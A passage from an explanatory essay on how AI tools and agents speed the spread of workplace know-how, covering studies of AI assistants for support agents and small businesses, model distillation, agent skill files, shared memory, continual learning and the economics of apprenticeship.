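The gains went mostly to less skilled and newer agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before and did slightly lower-quality work. Agents in their first month resolved about 0.7 more problems per hour, while those with more than a year's experience showed no gain.

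### Signs that know-how moved

Some of the results suggest that the assistant was supplying experience that agents lacked. It shortened chats by 15% on the topics an agent had met least often and by 10% on the topics the agent knew best, even after the researchers accounted for how common each topic was across the company. Helping slow workers most would not be enough to show this, because a tool that only saved typing might do the same.

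Weaker agents also began to write more like the best ones. The researchers converted the text of the chats into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and compared the lists using cosine similarity, the measure that Juhász and colleagues applied to technical manuals. The similarity between high-skill and low-skill agents rose from 0.55 without the assistant to 0.61 with it. An agent's own chats from different months had a similarity of only 0.67, so the assistant closed about half of the gap that it could reasonably have closed. Most of the change came from the low-skill agents.

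This does not show that the weaker agents had learned anything. Agents followed 38% of suggestions on average, and when two agents send the same suggested reply, their chats become more alike even if neither has learned anything. Some of the convergence may also be in language rather than technical skill, because the assistant made agents' English sound more American, especially in the Philippines.

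### Two months instead of eight

New agents started out resolving about 1.8 problems per hour, with or without the assistant. Those who never received it took eight to ten months to reach about 2.5. Those who had it from the start reached 2.5 in two months and passed 3 after five. By this measure, the assistant got newcomers to the same level four to five times as fast. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also make a more cautious comparison, in which agents with two months' experience and the assistant matched agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant, which implies they got there at least three times as fast.

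Another group of agents received the assistant in their fifth month. Until then they improved at the same pace as those who never received it, and afterwards they improved faster. This makes it less likely that the company gave the assistant to its quickest learners.

The factor could serve as k, the speed-up in know-how transfer, in the formula for total delay. If k is 4 and the know-how share s is one half, the total delay falls to 62.5% of its original length, which makes diffusion 1.6 times as fast. Even instant teaching would only double the speed, so a fourfold speed-up in transfer already gives most of the possible benefit.

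There are two reasons not to apply this number to a whole economy. The researchers avoid the term "learning curve" because they can't tell how much agents were learning and how much they were just following the assistant's suggestions. The curves also compare averages for different groups of people, and those groups probably differed more over time because new agents with the assistant were less likely to quit.

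The study also covers a job that people normally learn in months, whereas a loom mechanic may need years. The company's products and common problems were fairly stable. Most importantly, the know-how moved between colleagues at a company that had already decided to buy the assistant, owned the training data, and used the same software and procedures for everyone. A laggard mill would face all the delays that come before learning begins.

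### A larger trial at Alibaba

That assistant came into use about two years before ChatGPT. A later trial at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, was larger and fully randomised. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave 2,895 customer-service agents an assistant built on its Qwen language models, while 3,045 worked without it. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

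*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated both the effect of having access to the assistant and the effect of using it. The distinction matters because agents used its suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. To estimate the effect of use, the researchers essentially divided the effect of access by the amount of use that access produced.

| Outcome | Effect of having the assistant | Effect of using it in every chat |
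|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Customer returns with the same problem within three days | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Customers were a little happier, but their problems were no more likely to stay solved. The gains were much smaller than in the earlier study, even though every agent here was fairly new. The most likely reason is that there was less unwritten know-how to pass on. The chats averaged under eight minutes, far less than at the software company, and dealt with things like refunds and deliveries. All the agents could also already search a library of standard replies and procedures.

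As in the earlier study, the weakest agents gained most. Quality fell among the fifth of agents with the best previous ratings, whose customers gave lower ratings and came back more often with the same problem. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent longer away from each conversation and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues suggest that the tool disrupted work habits that had served these agents well.

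### Advice for business owners

Running a business poses more open-ended problems than answering a customer. For this reason, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, doubted that findings from well-defined writing tasks would carry over. They recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya and randomly gave half an AI adviser, a version of GPT-4 that the owners could message on WhatsApp, and the other half an online guide to running a business. The trial ran from May to November 2023, and 80% of the owners had never used generative AI.

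The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenues or profits. But owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of the AI adviser, while those whose businesses were doing well may have gained more than 15%. The difference between the two groups is better established than either figure.

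*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' account in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that both groups asked similar questions and got similar answers but acted on different suggestions. Everyone received a mix of generic ideas, such as cutting prices or advertising more, and ideas suited to their business. The weaker owners tended to choose the generic ones, which raised their costs or reduced their margins without bringing in enough customers. Among the stronger owners, one with a cybercafe began renting out gaming accessories, and one with a car wash started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

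Unlike the consultants in the Indian mills, the WhatsApp adviser left owners to choose what to do, so using its advice took judgement that struggling owners were most likely to lack. The recipient's lack of background was also the largest barrier in Szulanski's survey.

Many people now use AI in this open-ended way. OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) estimates that at least four million Americans used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, start, run or grow a business. Current models are far better than GPT-4 and may give fewer generic answers, but owners still have to tell them enough about the business and decide what to do. Researchers have registered more trials of AI advisers with 600 informal firms in Indonesia, entrepreneurs in Uganda and self-employed people in Tanzania. These trials should show whether the Kenyan pattern holds elsewhere.

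### Tools that come with the choice already made

Small firms seem to do better when AI does a specific job for them. In 2024, a large Chinese e-commerce platform added AI tools to the software its sellers use to run their shops. The tools write product descriptions, edit pictures, compare a shop with its competitors, and suggest products and suppliers, using data from the whole platform. After a free month, they cost about $14 a month.

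In *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared smaller sellers that adopted the tools with similar sellers that did not. Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, mostly through more orders, and the smallest firms gained most in proportion to their size. The adopters also spent less staff time on each order.

Sellers chose whether to adopt, and those already planning to expand would have had more reason to. The researchers used a second statistical method to address this and got similar results, but the finding that a $14 subscription raised sales by half still calls for some caution. Higher sales also don't necessarily mean higher profit.

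An owner in Kenya had to turn a suggestion to advertise into an advertisement and decide whether it was worth the money, while a Chinese seller received a finished product page. The Chinese platform could also draw on what had sold in thousands of other shops, whereas the Kenyan adviser was a general-purpose model that had to rely largely on what each owner told it.

Using AI well is itself a kind of know-how. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, all of which received technical training and access to leading models. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* explains that one randomly chosen group also received case studies of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice. The firms given case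 studies found 44% more uses for AI, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

Here people passed know-how about AI to other people, largely in writing. That is encouraging for the lagging mill, since a good case study is easy to share. But the revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of startups. Many young firms have little revenue, so a few successes can nearly double a group's average. One startup went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme.

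Older firms may find it harder to make such changes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more*, reports JPMorganChase Institute data on 124,000 small businesses. Regular AI users made about $47,000 more in their first year, but firms at least eight years old saw no gain. The data are observational, and businesses that take up AI probably differ from others in other ways. Still, the pattern resembles that of the early French cotton mills, where much of the improvement came from newcomers.

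### Hands-on skill

A support agent can send an AI's suggested reply unchanged, but a mechanic told to replace a bearing still has to do the physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps with such work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on biology tasks without human guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

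Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences on individual tasks.

Only nine people succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates was 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the interval was still compatible with no effect. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on beginners, but weaker evidence about today's models or workers who already have some manual skill.

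The result is still striking because models were already outperforming experts on some written tests of biological knowledge. An expert watching a beginner can notice a mistake the beginner is unaware of, but a chatbot usually has only the information the beginner thinks to give it. Von Hippel's machine designers had the same difficulty when they were away from the factory.

Many manual jobs also involve decisions, and AI can pass on expertise in making them more easily than it can pass on manual skill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of taxi drivers by Kanazawa and colleagues, in which an AI tool suggested routes where drivers were likely to find customers. The tool cut the time drivers spent searching by 5%, and the least skilled drivers benefited most.

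In the invented repair log for the frontier mill, a new bearing fixed the loom in 90% of cases and a tighter belt in 30%. If we take those rates at face value, a trainee who can do both repairs but picks one at random succeeds 60% of the time. Following the model's advice to fit a bearing every time raises this to 90%. If the trainee botches half of the bearing replacements that would otherwise have worked, choosing at random succeeds 37.5% of the time and following the advice 45%. These mistakes reduce the benefit of the same advice from 30 percentage points to 7.5.

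### When the expertise gets through

Across these studies, weaker workers gained most when the AI had learned from many examples of the same job and they could use its output immediately. They did badly when they had to separate good advice from bad. Fast feedback probably helps too. A support agent sees within minutes how a customer reacts, but a shopkeeper who cuts prices may not know for months whether it was a mistake.

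These conditions are plausible but untested. The Kenyan and Chinese studies differ in country, model, type of business and research method, and any of those could explain the different results. A better test would give one group of struggling owners open-ended advice and give a similar group a tool that used their accounts to recommend a single action.

Skilled people need a different kind of protection, since their work can suffer if they follow advice that is worse than their own judgement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than both the AI alone and the best human decision-makers. The top support agents followed more suggestions over time, although the quality of their work had slipped. A firm could let its best workers turn the tool off, or limit its suggestions to problems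 they rarely see.

A system that used the laggard mill's own records to recommend specific repairs would resemble the support assistant, while a chatbot that the owner asked how to raise profits would be closer to the Kenyan adviser. The repair system would take much more work to set up.

### Learning from the tool or leaning on it

The best evidence on whether people learn from the support assistant comes from technical faults that sometimes cut off its suggestions for a few minutes to a few hours. If agents had only been relying on it without learning, they should have returned to their old speed during these outages.

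When an outage cut off the assistant a month after agents first received it, they handled chats hardly faster than before they had it. After three months with the assistant, agents were faster even during an outage. The improvement was concentrated among those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start. Agents who had often ignored the suggestions showed no improvement during outages, no matter how long ago they had received the assistant.

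This looks like a form of apprenticeship. The assistant gave agents examples when they needed them, and those who tried the examples could see how customers responded. It did not explain the rules of good support work, which the best agents might not have been able to state. The company's earlier coaching was a short weekly session in which a busy manager might only tell an agent to work faster.

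The evidence has weaknesses. Outages were rare and did not happen at random, and the estimates are imprecise. The researchers could measure only how long chats lasted during an outage, not whether agents solved the problem. Agents who chose to follow the suggestions may also have already been keener to learn.

People seem to learn less from other tools. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research showing that people learn less about an area by following GPS directions than by using a map. Support agents may have learned more because they kept practising without help. Even when the assistant was working normally, it made no suggestions in 30 to 40% of chats. At Alibaba, agents increasingly sent suggestions unchanged as the trial went on, while the share they edited stayed about the same. As AI systems improve, they will leave people less to do unaided, and this accidental practice may disappear.

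A best practice may spread even if people rely on an AI tool without learning from it. A seller whose product pages improve with the tool's help gets more orders whether or not anyone in the shop has learned to write them, as long as the subscription continues. Learning matters more when the tool fails, when a problem is new, or when someone has to judge whether the tool's advice is wrong.

Firms can encourage learning by changing when the AI's advice appears. Kumar and colleagues found that students learned more from AI explanations of maths problems if they had first tried the problems themselves. A mill could ask its mechanics to record their own diagnosis before showing them the model's. Each repair would take a little longer, and a manager judged on how many looms are running today may not want to wait.

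## Copying skills from one AI agent to another

AI advice helps only if a person understands it, judges it and acts on it. An AI agent that does the work itself removes the need for those steps. If an agent planned the maintenance at the frontier mill, the laggard mill might acquire the skill by installing a copy of the agent, without anyone there having to learn it.

### Patel's automated firms

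Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology interview podcast, offers the boldest version of this idea. His essay *What fully automated firms will look like* imagines companies whose workers and managers are all AI systems able to do almost anything a person can. Patel argues that, however clever these systems were, their biggest advantage would be that they are digital. A company could copy its best engineer a million times, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". It could also copy a whole team, whereas a mechanic hired from a better mill can't bring the production planners along.

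The copies would also pool what they learned. A human chief executive knows a large company mainly through filtered reports, but a central AI could absorb what every copy had seen and send out new copies that knew all of it. Patel also draws on the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best companies don't multiply until they have taken over every market. Branwen's answer is that companies consist of people and so can't reproduce themselves, but Patel thinks AI firms could.

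If Patel is right, slow transfer of know-how would cause almost none of the delay wherever AI did the work. Experts would no longer be scarce in the way Soviet experts were in China. But he is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work, and the essay is about AI systems more capable than today's. Existing methods of passing skills between AI systems do parts of what he describes, and each loses something.

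### Copying the weights

Copying a model's weights copies its skill exactly, including the parts that nobody can explain. It is also quick. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits a second would transfer it in about 13 minutes.

Patel writes that an extra copy of a top engineer would cost "pennies". That is plausible for the file, but a copy does nothing until it runs on a computer, and the essay accepts that filling a role would cost as much as the computing it uses. If training a specialist costs F and running one copy for a year costs c, then n copies working for a year cost, per copy,

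F/n + c.

Suppose the training cost, F, is $10 million and the additional cost of each copy, c, is $20,000. Ten copies would cost $1,020,000 each, and ten thousand would cost $21,000 each. Making more copies spreads the training cost but does not reduce c.

Copying an agent's weights leaves out what it learned after training. An agent that spends a month planning repairs at the frontier mill normally has the same weights at the end. What it learned about the looms is in its notes and records, so a laggard that copied only the weights would get the agent as it was before it started work there.

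The skills in a commercial model's weights are already available to any firm that pays for access, so the two mills can rent the same model at the same time. The remaining difference between them is the knowledge that the model did not get from its training.

### Training on new examples

A firm can put experience from a job into a model's weights by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of that job. The firm collects the examples, discards the bad ones, runs the training, and tests the result on cases it held back. It can then copy the fine-tuned model as cheaply as the original. But training on one job can make a model worse at others, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The firm also has to repeat the fine-tuning when it moves to a better base model.

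In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a case where this would not be worth the cost. A biologist told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has many other small tasks like this one, so building a training process for each would cost more than it saved. In von Hippel's terms, the cost C is large and the number of future uses n is small.

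Distillation uses another model as the source of examples. The developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the useful answers, and trains a "student" model on them. In the simplest version, training adjusts the student's weights θ to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ).

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is the teacher's answer, and p is the probability that the student would give the same answer. The student can pick up habits that nobody has described, much as an apprentice does. But the sum includes only questions that somebody asked, so the student may miss abilities those questions did not require. It can also learn any of the teacher's mistakes that the developer failed to remove.

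Copying skills can require relatively few examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, but it can put selected skills into a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

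### Distillation between rivals

Distillation now transfers capabilities quickly between organisations that do not cooperate. The scientists who built the TEA laser could decide how much to tell a visitor, but a company that sells its model's answers to the public has more trouble keeping them from competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, although distillation is not itself illegal and developers in many countries use it.

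On 8 September 2026, according to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In private talks in Chengdu in July, US officials had warned Chinese regulators that some of this activity could amount to intellectual property theft. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it involved theft, but made no concrete commitments.

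The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their own account, since the US government is tightening chip controls and the developers would like credit for their work. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American models' answers.

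The Reuters investigation drew on more than 300 Chinese documents, which show distillation moving from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Chinese companies have built software to automate the process and employ specialists to prepare the training material. A company using distillation therefore needs skilled engineers and a reasonably good model of its own.

The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who relied too heavily on distillation could become dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Distillation can help a developer get closer to the leading models, but it is a poor way to surpass the model being copied.

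### Skill files

Writing instructions that any agent can read is much simpler. Skill files, like those that AI can write from recordings of office tasks, hold such instructions and sometimes come with scripts or reference documents. The agent first sees only the file's name and a short description. If these seem to match the task, it opens the full instructions and follows them. The median file is under 5 kilobytes, so sending it takes almost no time. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million skill files in public and commercial collections, including some duplicates.

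Unlike weights, skill files leave out whatever their author could not put into words. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong, which would not teach anyone to play.

Much useful work is easier to explain in writing than playing the saxophone. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it on 87 tasks, with and without files written by experts. The files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In one task, the agent had to find the measuring stations where rivers had flooded. Without a file, agents improvised statistical methods and succeeded 1.9% of the time. The expert's file named the standard method and explained how to run it, which raised their success rate to 68.5%.

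Gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 percentage points, and smallest in mathematics, at 9.7 points, probably because the models already contained more of the knowledge needed for mathematics. The files reduced the success rate on 13 tasks, for example by prescribing an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) also warns that a file whose assumptions do not fit the task can mislead an agent.

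Conditions in these tests were more favourable than in most workplaces. The files scored 10.1 out of 12 for quality on average, compared with 6.2 for skill files in general. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that almost all the evidence comes from tests in which someone had already picked the right file for the task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) removed this help in stages, using 84 of the *SkillsBench* tasks. The table shows its results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model.

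| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Expert files for the task, with orders to open them all | 55.4% |
| The same files, to open or ignore | 51.2% |
| The same files mixed with others | 43.5% |
| A search of about 34,000 files that included the expert ones | 40.1% |
| The same search without the expert files | 38.4% |
| No files | 35.4% |

The benefit shrank from 20 points to 3. Two weaker models did slightly worse with the files they found in the last search than with no files, although differences of one or two points could be due to chance. When the files were relevant, agents recovered much of the lost benefit by rewriting them to suit the task.

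As with the struggling business owners in Kenya, getting advice was easier than choosing which advice to use. Newer models still have this difficulty. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested eight models on whether they opened the right file, followed it, and avoided forbidden operations. The best set-up scored 0.613 out of 1.

### Files that agents write for themselves

If experts have to write every file, good practice will spread only as fast as they find time to write. Li and colleagues therefore asked agents to study a task and write a file for it, then had a fresh agent attempt the task with only that file. In all three set-ups they tested, agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower with these files than with none.

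The researchers examined a sample of the attempts and found that the second agent often never opened the file. In other cases, writing the file used up effort that should have gone into the task. Some files were wrong or carelessly written. For measuring vital signs by radar, an expert's file included instructions to cross-check the result in several ways. The agent's own file had a single script instead, with limits too loose to catch an implausible answer.

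Agents write better instruction files when they get outside feedback on whether the instructions work. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 tasks chosen because agents usually failed them without a file but could complete them with one written by a person. Agents succeeded 10% of the time without files and 75% of the time with human-written ones. The best automatic method for writing files closed about 45% of that gap. Repeated revision helped when a teacher with access to the human-written file answered the agent's questions, but further rounds did not help agents that reviewed only their own work.

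In *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote a file and attempted a task, and an automatic check marked the attempt as a pass or a fail. After a failure, the system identified which of the file's instructions the agent had followed and which it had ignored, revised the file, and tried again up to five times. The table shows how many of 207 tasks each model completed.

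| Model | No file | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88 | 90 | 143 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85 | 90 | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 71 | 134 |

Some of these successes were luck, because revision stopped the first time an agent passed. But when Tan and colleagues re-ran one set of revised files, about 86% of the improvement remained. More seriously, they revised and tested each file on the same task. The results are good evidence that agents can learn to repeat a job reliably, which is much of what a firm needs, but they don't show how agents would handle a new job. A mill would also need its own pass-or-fail check, and a loom that passes today may still stop next week.

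The revised files helped other models, but less than files those models had revised themselves. On 52 tasks, Opus 4.8 completed 9 with its own first drafts, 17 with files revised by GPT-5.5, and 26 with files it had revised itself. For DeepSeek the figures were 9, 18 and 22. GPT-5.5's files therefore gave Opus about half the improvement it got from its own revisions, and DeepSeek about two-thirds. These shares are rough because each count comes from a single run, and somewhat too high because the first drafts were worse than no file at all.

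### Shared memory

Agents can also add to a shared pool of experience as they work, without anyone deciding to write a file. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, built such a system for agents that serve different users. After a job, the system records the procedure without the user's personal details and adds it to the pool. An agent starting a new job receives up to five relevant entries from its own memory and the pool, and looks up its user's preferences separately.

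Hu and colleagues tested four models on web browsing, personal services and programming. Agents that could use the shared pool scored 0.2 to 4.1 percentage points higher on the main measures than agents that had only their own memory. Sharing helped most when an agent had little relevant experience. *XferAgent* (2026) found that different kinds of agents could also benefit from one another's experience, although its method handles only experience that can be expressed as text.

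These gains are real but small. An agent with access to the pool gets a few useful notes, but they cover only a small part of what the other agents have seen.

### Can copies merge what they learn?

Copies can merge their experience as Patel imagines only if each copy learns from its work. Patel thinks the main reason companies have not been able to use AI models like employees is that the models lack continual learning, the ability to keep and build on what they learn while working. When he writes an essay with a model, its suggestions improve after he corrects a few paragraphs, but only until the session ends. Saving a summary of the session helps only partly. He found that a coding agent would undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

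Continual learning is still an unsolved research problem in late 2026. The agents in the recent studies of skill files and shared memory stored what they learned as text outside the model and did not change its weights. Google Research's *The sleep framework* proposes a way for language models to retain knowledge as they keep learning. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from experience. The company has yet to build its product, but Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports Sutton's opinion that catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old knowledge as it learns new things, is "totally curable".

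Forecasts differ by several years. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. One of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, replied by putting the even-odds date at the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. If that happens, Patel's date is likely too late.

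The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who also replied to Patel, thinks reinforcement learning could work much like human learning on the job. Current systems are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he regards these as differences of degree. Slow learning also matters less for a system that can learn something once and use it in many copies.

A slower kind of merging doesn't need continual learning. A company can collect records from all its agents, retrain the model every month, and send out the new weights, much as operators of self-driving fleets learn from the data their cars send back. Each agent would be up to a month behind the others, which is short compared with the years that good practices now take to spread. The lack of continual learning therefore matters less for diffusion than Patel suggests in his essays. But this works only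 for jobs that leave good records, and only if the firms holding them agree to share them.

### From one robot to another

A robot's skill can also be stored in a model's weights. The model takes in camera images and readings from the joints and sends commands to the motors. A factory with a hundred identical arms in identical positions can load the same weights into all of them, and they should behave in much the same way.

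A skill copied to a robot with a different body can fail because the same command produces a different result. Suppose one arm reaches a bearing 80 centimetres from its shoulder. A second arm has the same design, but each section is 20% longer. If it sets its joints to the same angles, its hand will be 96 centimetres from its shoulder and miss the bearing by 16 centimetres. Engineers can avoid this by storing the path the hand should take and letting each robot calculate its own joint movements. This doesn't help if the second robot lacks a sensor or grip that the skill requires. For example, an arm with no sense of touch can't feel whether a bearing is rough, even with an exact copy of the software.

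Moving a copied skill to a new building can be as hard as moving it to a new body. Patel says in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that developers have to collect data in a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry. A few homes would be enough if robots could easily apply what they learned in one kitchen to another. He blames the way robots learn, because people with very little training can do useful work by controlling existing robots remotely. If he is right, a robot that learned as people do could adapt a copied skill to an unfamiliar mill after some practice. With current methods, the lagging mill would probably have to collect data on its own looms and layout before a repair robot from the frontier mill was much use.

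### What stays behind

Hu and colleagues tested agents on deliveries, travel and similar personal requests, and their results give some idea of how much depends on knowing a particular customer. With no memory, the model Qwen 3.6-27B completed 7% of the jobs. Access to the user's preferences raised this to 27%, and adding experience, including that of other agents, raised it only to 29%. Giving agents other users' preferences as well brought no further benefit on average. Preferences naturally matter more in personal service than they would in a mill. *MemCo* (2026) makes the more general point that the value of shared experience can depend on where the receiving agent works.

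Patel gives the example of a video editor who, after six months, understands his preferences, his channel and his audience. An editor from another podcast could not supply that knowledge. A new AI employee could learn some local knowledge in minutes by reading a company's messages and documents, but few teams write down whose estimates to trust or which customer calls every order urgent. Even in Patel's automated economy, a carmaker that could copy Tesla's engineers would still lack the data Tesla has collected from its cars.

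Local knowledge limits how much even perfect copying could speed up the transfer of know-how. Suppose a mechanic takes four years to master the looms in one mill, and spends three of those years learning things that are true of looms anywhere. A copied agent would save a less productive mill those three years. If the agent then learned the rest as fast as a person, the mill would still wait a year, so know-how would transfer four times as fast even though the copying took minutes. If half of the mechanic's knowledge were local, it would transfer only twice as fast. An agent that learned on the job more slowly than a person would save less time, unless that mill's own mechanics could tell it what they know about their looms.

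## Why workers and firms keep know-how to themselves

A mechanic who tells an AI agent everything he knows about a mill's looms may make himself easier to replace, and a leading mill that shares its repair logs may help its competitors. Easier copying may give both more reason to keep their know-how secret, because a single leak can now do more damage.

### Why a master might teach slowly

*Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) models an expert who could teach a novice everything instantly and at no cost. The novice has no money and can leave at any time, and nobody can enforce a promise to pay later. If the expert taught everything on the first day, the novice would leave and the expert would earn nothing. The expert therefore teaches a little for free, so that the novice can be useful, and then teaches the rest in exchange for unpaid work.

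Suppose a fully trained mechanic produces $100,000 a year, and both master and trainee value a dollar received a year from now at 70 cents today. (Real people are more patient, but this keeps the example short.) The table shows the best the master can do with different lengths of training.

| Years of unpaid work | What the trainee produces each year | Value to the master today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $0 |
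| 1 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| 2 | $49,000, $70,000 | $98,000 |
| 3 | $34,300, $49,000, $70,000 | $102,900 |
| 4 | $24,010, $34,300, $49,000, $70,000 | $96,040 |

The master gains most by spreading the training over three years. In the third year, the trainee could leave and earn $70,000 a year from then on, or work one more year for nothing and earn $100,000 a year afterwards. Both options are worth about $233,000 today, so he is just willing to stay. If the master had taught him any more by then, he would leave. The slow training wastes output worth $116,100 today, which is more than the master gains from it.

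In general, if F is the output of a fully trained worker and δ is the value today of a dollar next year, n years of unpaid work are worth

n × δⁿ × F

to the master. This is largest when n is about 1/|ln δ|. The master begins by teaching enough for the trainee to produce about 37% of full output, or 1/e, which Garicano and Rayo (2017) call the "1/e rule". (The example gives 34% because it uses whole years.)

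At an interest rate of 5%, the formula implies about 20 years of training. Adam Smith thought the usual seven-year apprenticeship was already too long. The model leaves out other teachers, and most real trainees could learn from them, so it is better at explaining why someone would teach slowly than at predicting how long training lasts.

*Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2017) models a master who also chooses how hard the trainee works. The master demands too much work as well as too many years of it, and much of the early work is menial because a beginner can do little else. Fudenberg and Rayo cite a study of American surgical residents, who spent about 95 to 100 hours a week in hospital, including about 20 on menial tasks. This fits the model, but surgery would take years to learn even from a teacher who held nothing back. In *Why Do Trainees Get Stuck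 with So Much Grunt Work?* (Kellogg Insight, 2018), Rayo warns that if regulators limit only trainees' hours, hospitals will make training longer.

In the basic model, training takes time only because the master deliberately slows it down. The master could already teach everything instantly, so a better teaching tool would change nothing as long as the master controlled it. But an AI tutor that a trainee could use without the master's permission would stop the master from rationing the knowledge.

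### When AI does the trainee's chores

AI may also take over the work that compensates firms for training beginners. *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano's post on Silicon Continent, gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. If AI can review the contracts, the firm loses much of its reason to train beginners.

In *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), Garicano and Rayo find that AI's effect on training depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable for the master as before AI. Below that, the master has less knowledge left to sell, and training gets shorter. If AI keeps advancing, masters may stop offering training at all.

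In the mechanic's case, suppose AI can do any work worth less than $50,000 a year, which makes the ratio 2. The master then has to teach the trainee up to that level for free, so only the one-year plan in the table, worth $70,000, is still possible. But if AI also raises a trained mechanic's output to $150,000, the ratio is 3 and the three-year plan is possible again.

Shorter training would spread know-how faster if masters continued to offer it. If they stopped, people and AI systems would eventually have fewer experts to learn from. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes a worst case in which society gradually loses knowledge. He suggests that universities could prevent this by teaching students enough to start work above the level of AI.

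### Football makers in Pakistan

Ordinary workers can also slow the spread of a practice if the owner relies on them to judge it. The best evidence comes from Sialkot in Pakistan, where about 135 firms make 30 million footballs a year. The usual ball has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Atkin, Verhoogen and colleagues invented a die that wasted less material. According to Columbia News' *Columbia Economists Use Soccer Balls to Study the Adoption of Innovative Technology*, the new die raised the number of pentagons per sheet from at most 256 to about 272. It cut total costs by about 1%, in an industry with average profit margins of 8%.

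In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms. They expected these firms to adopt it quickly and planned to study how it spread to others. After 15 months, only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls.

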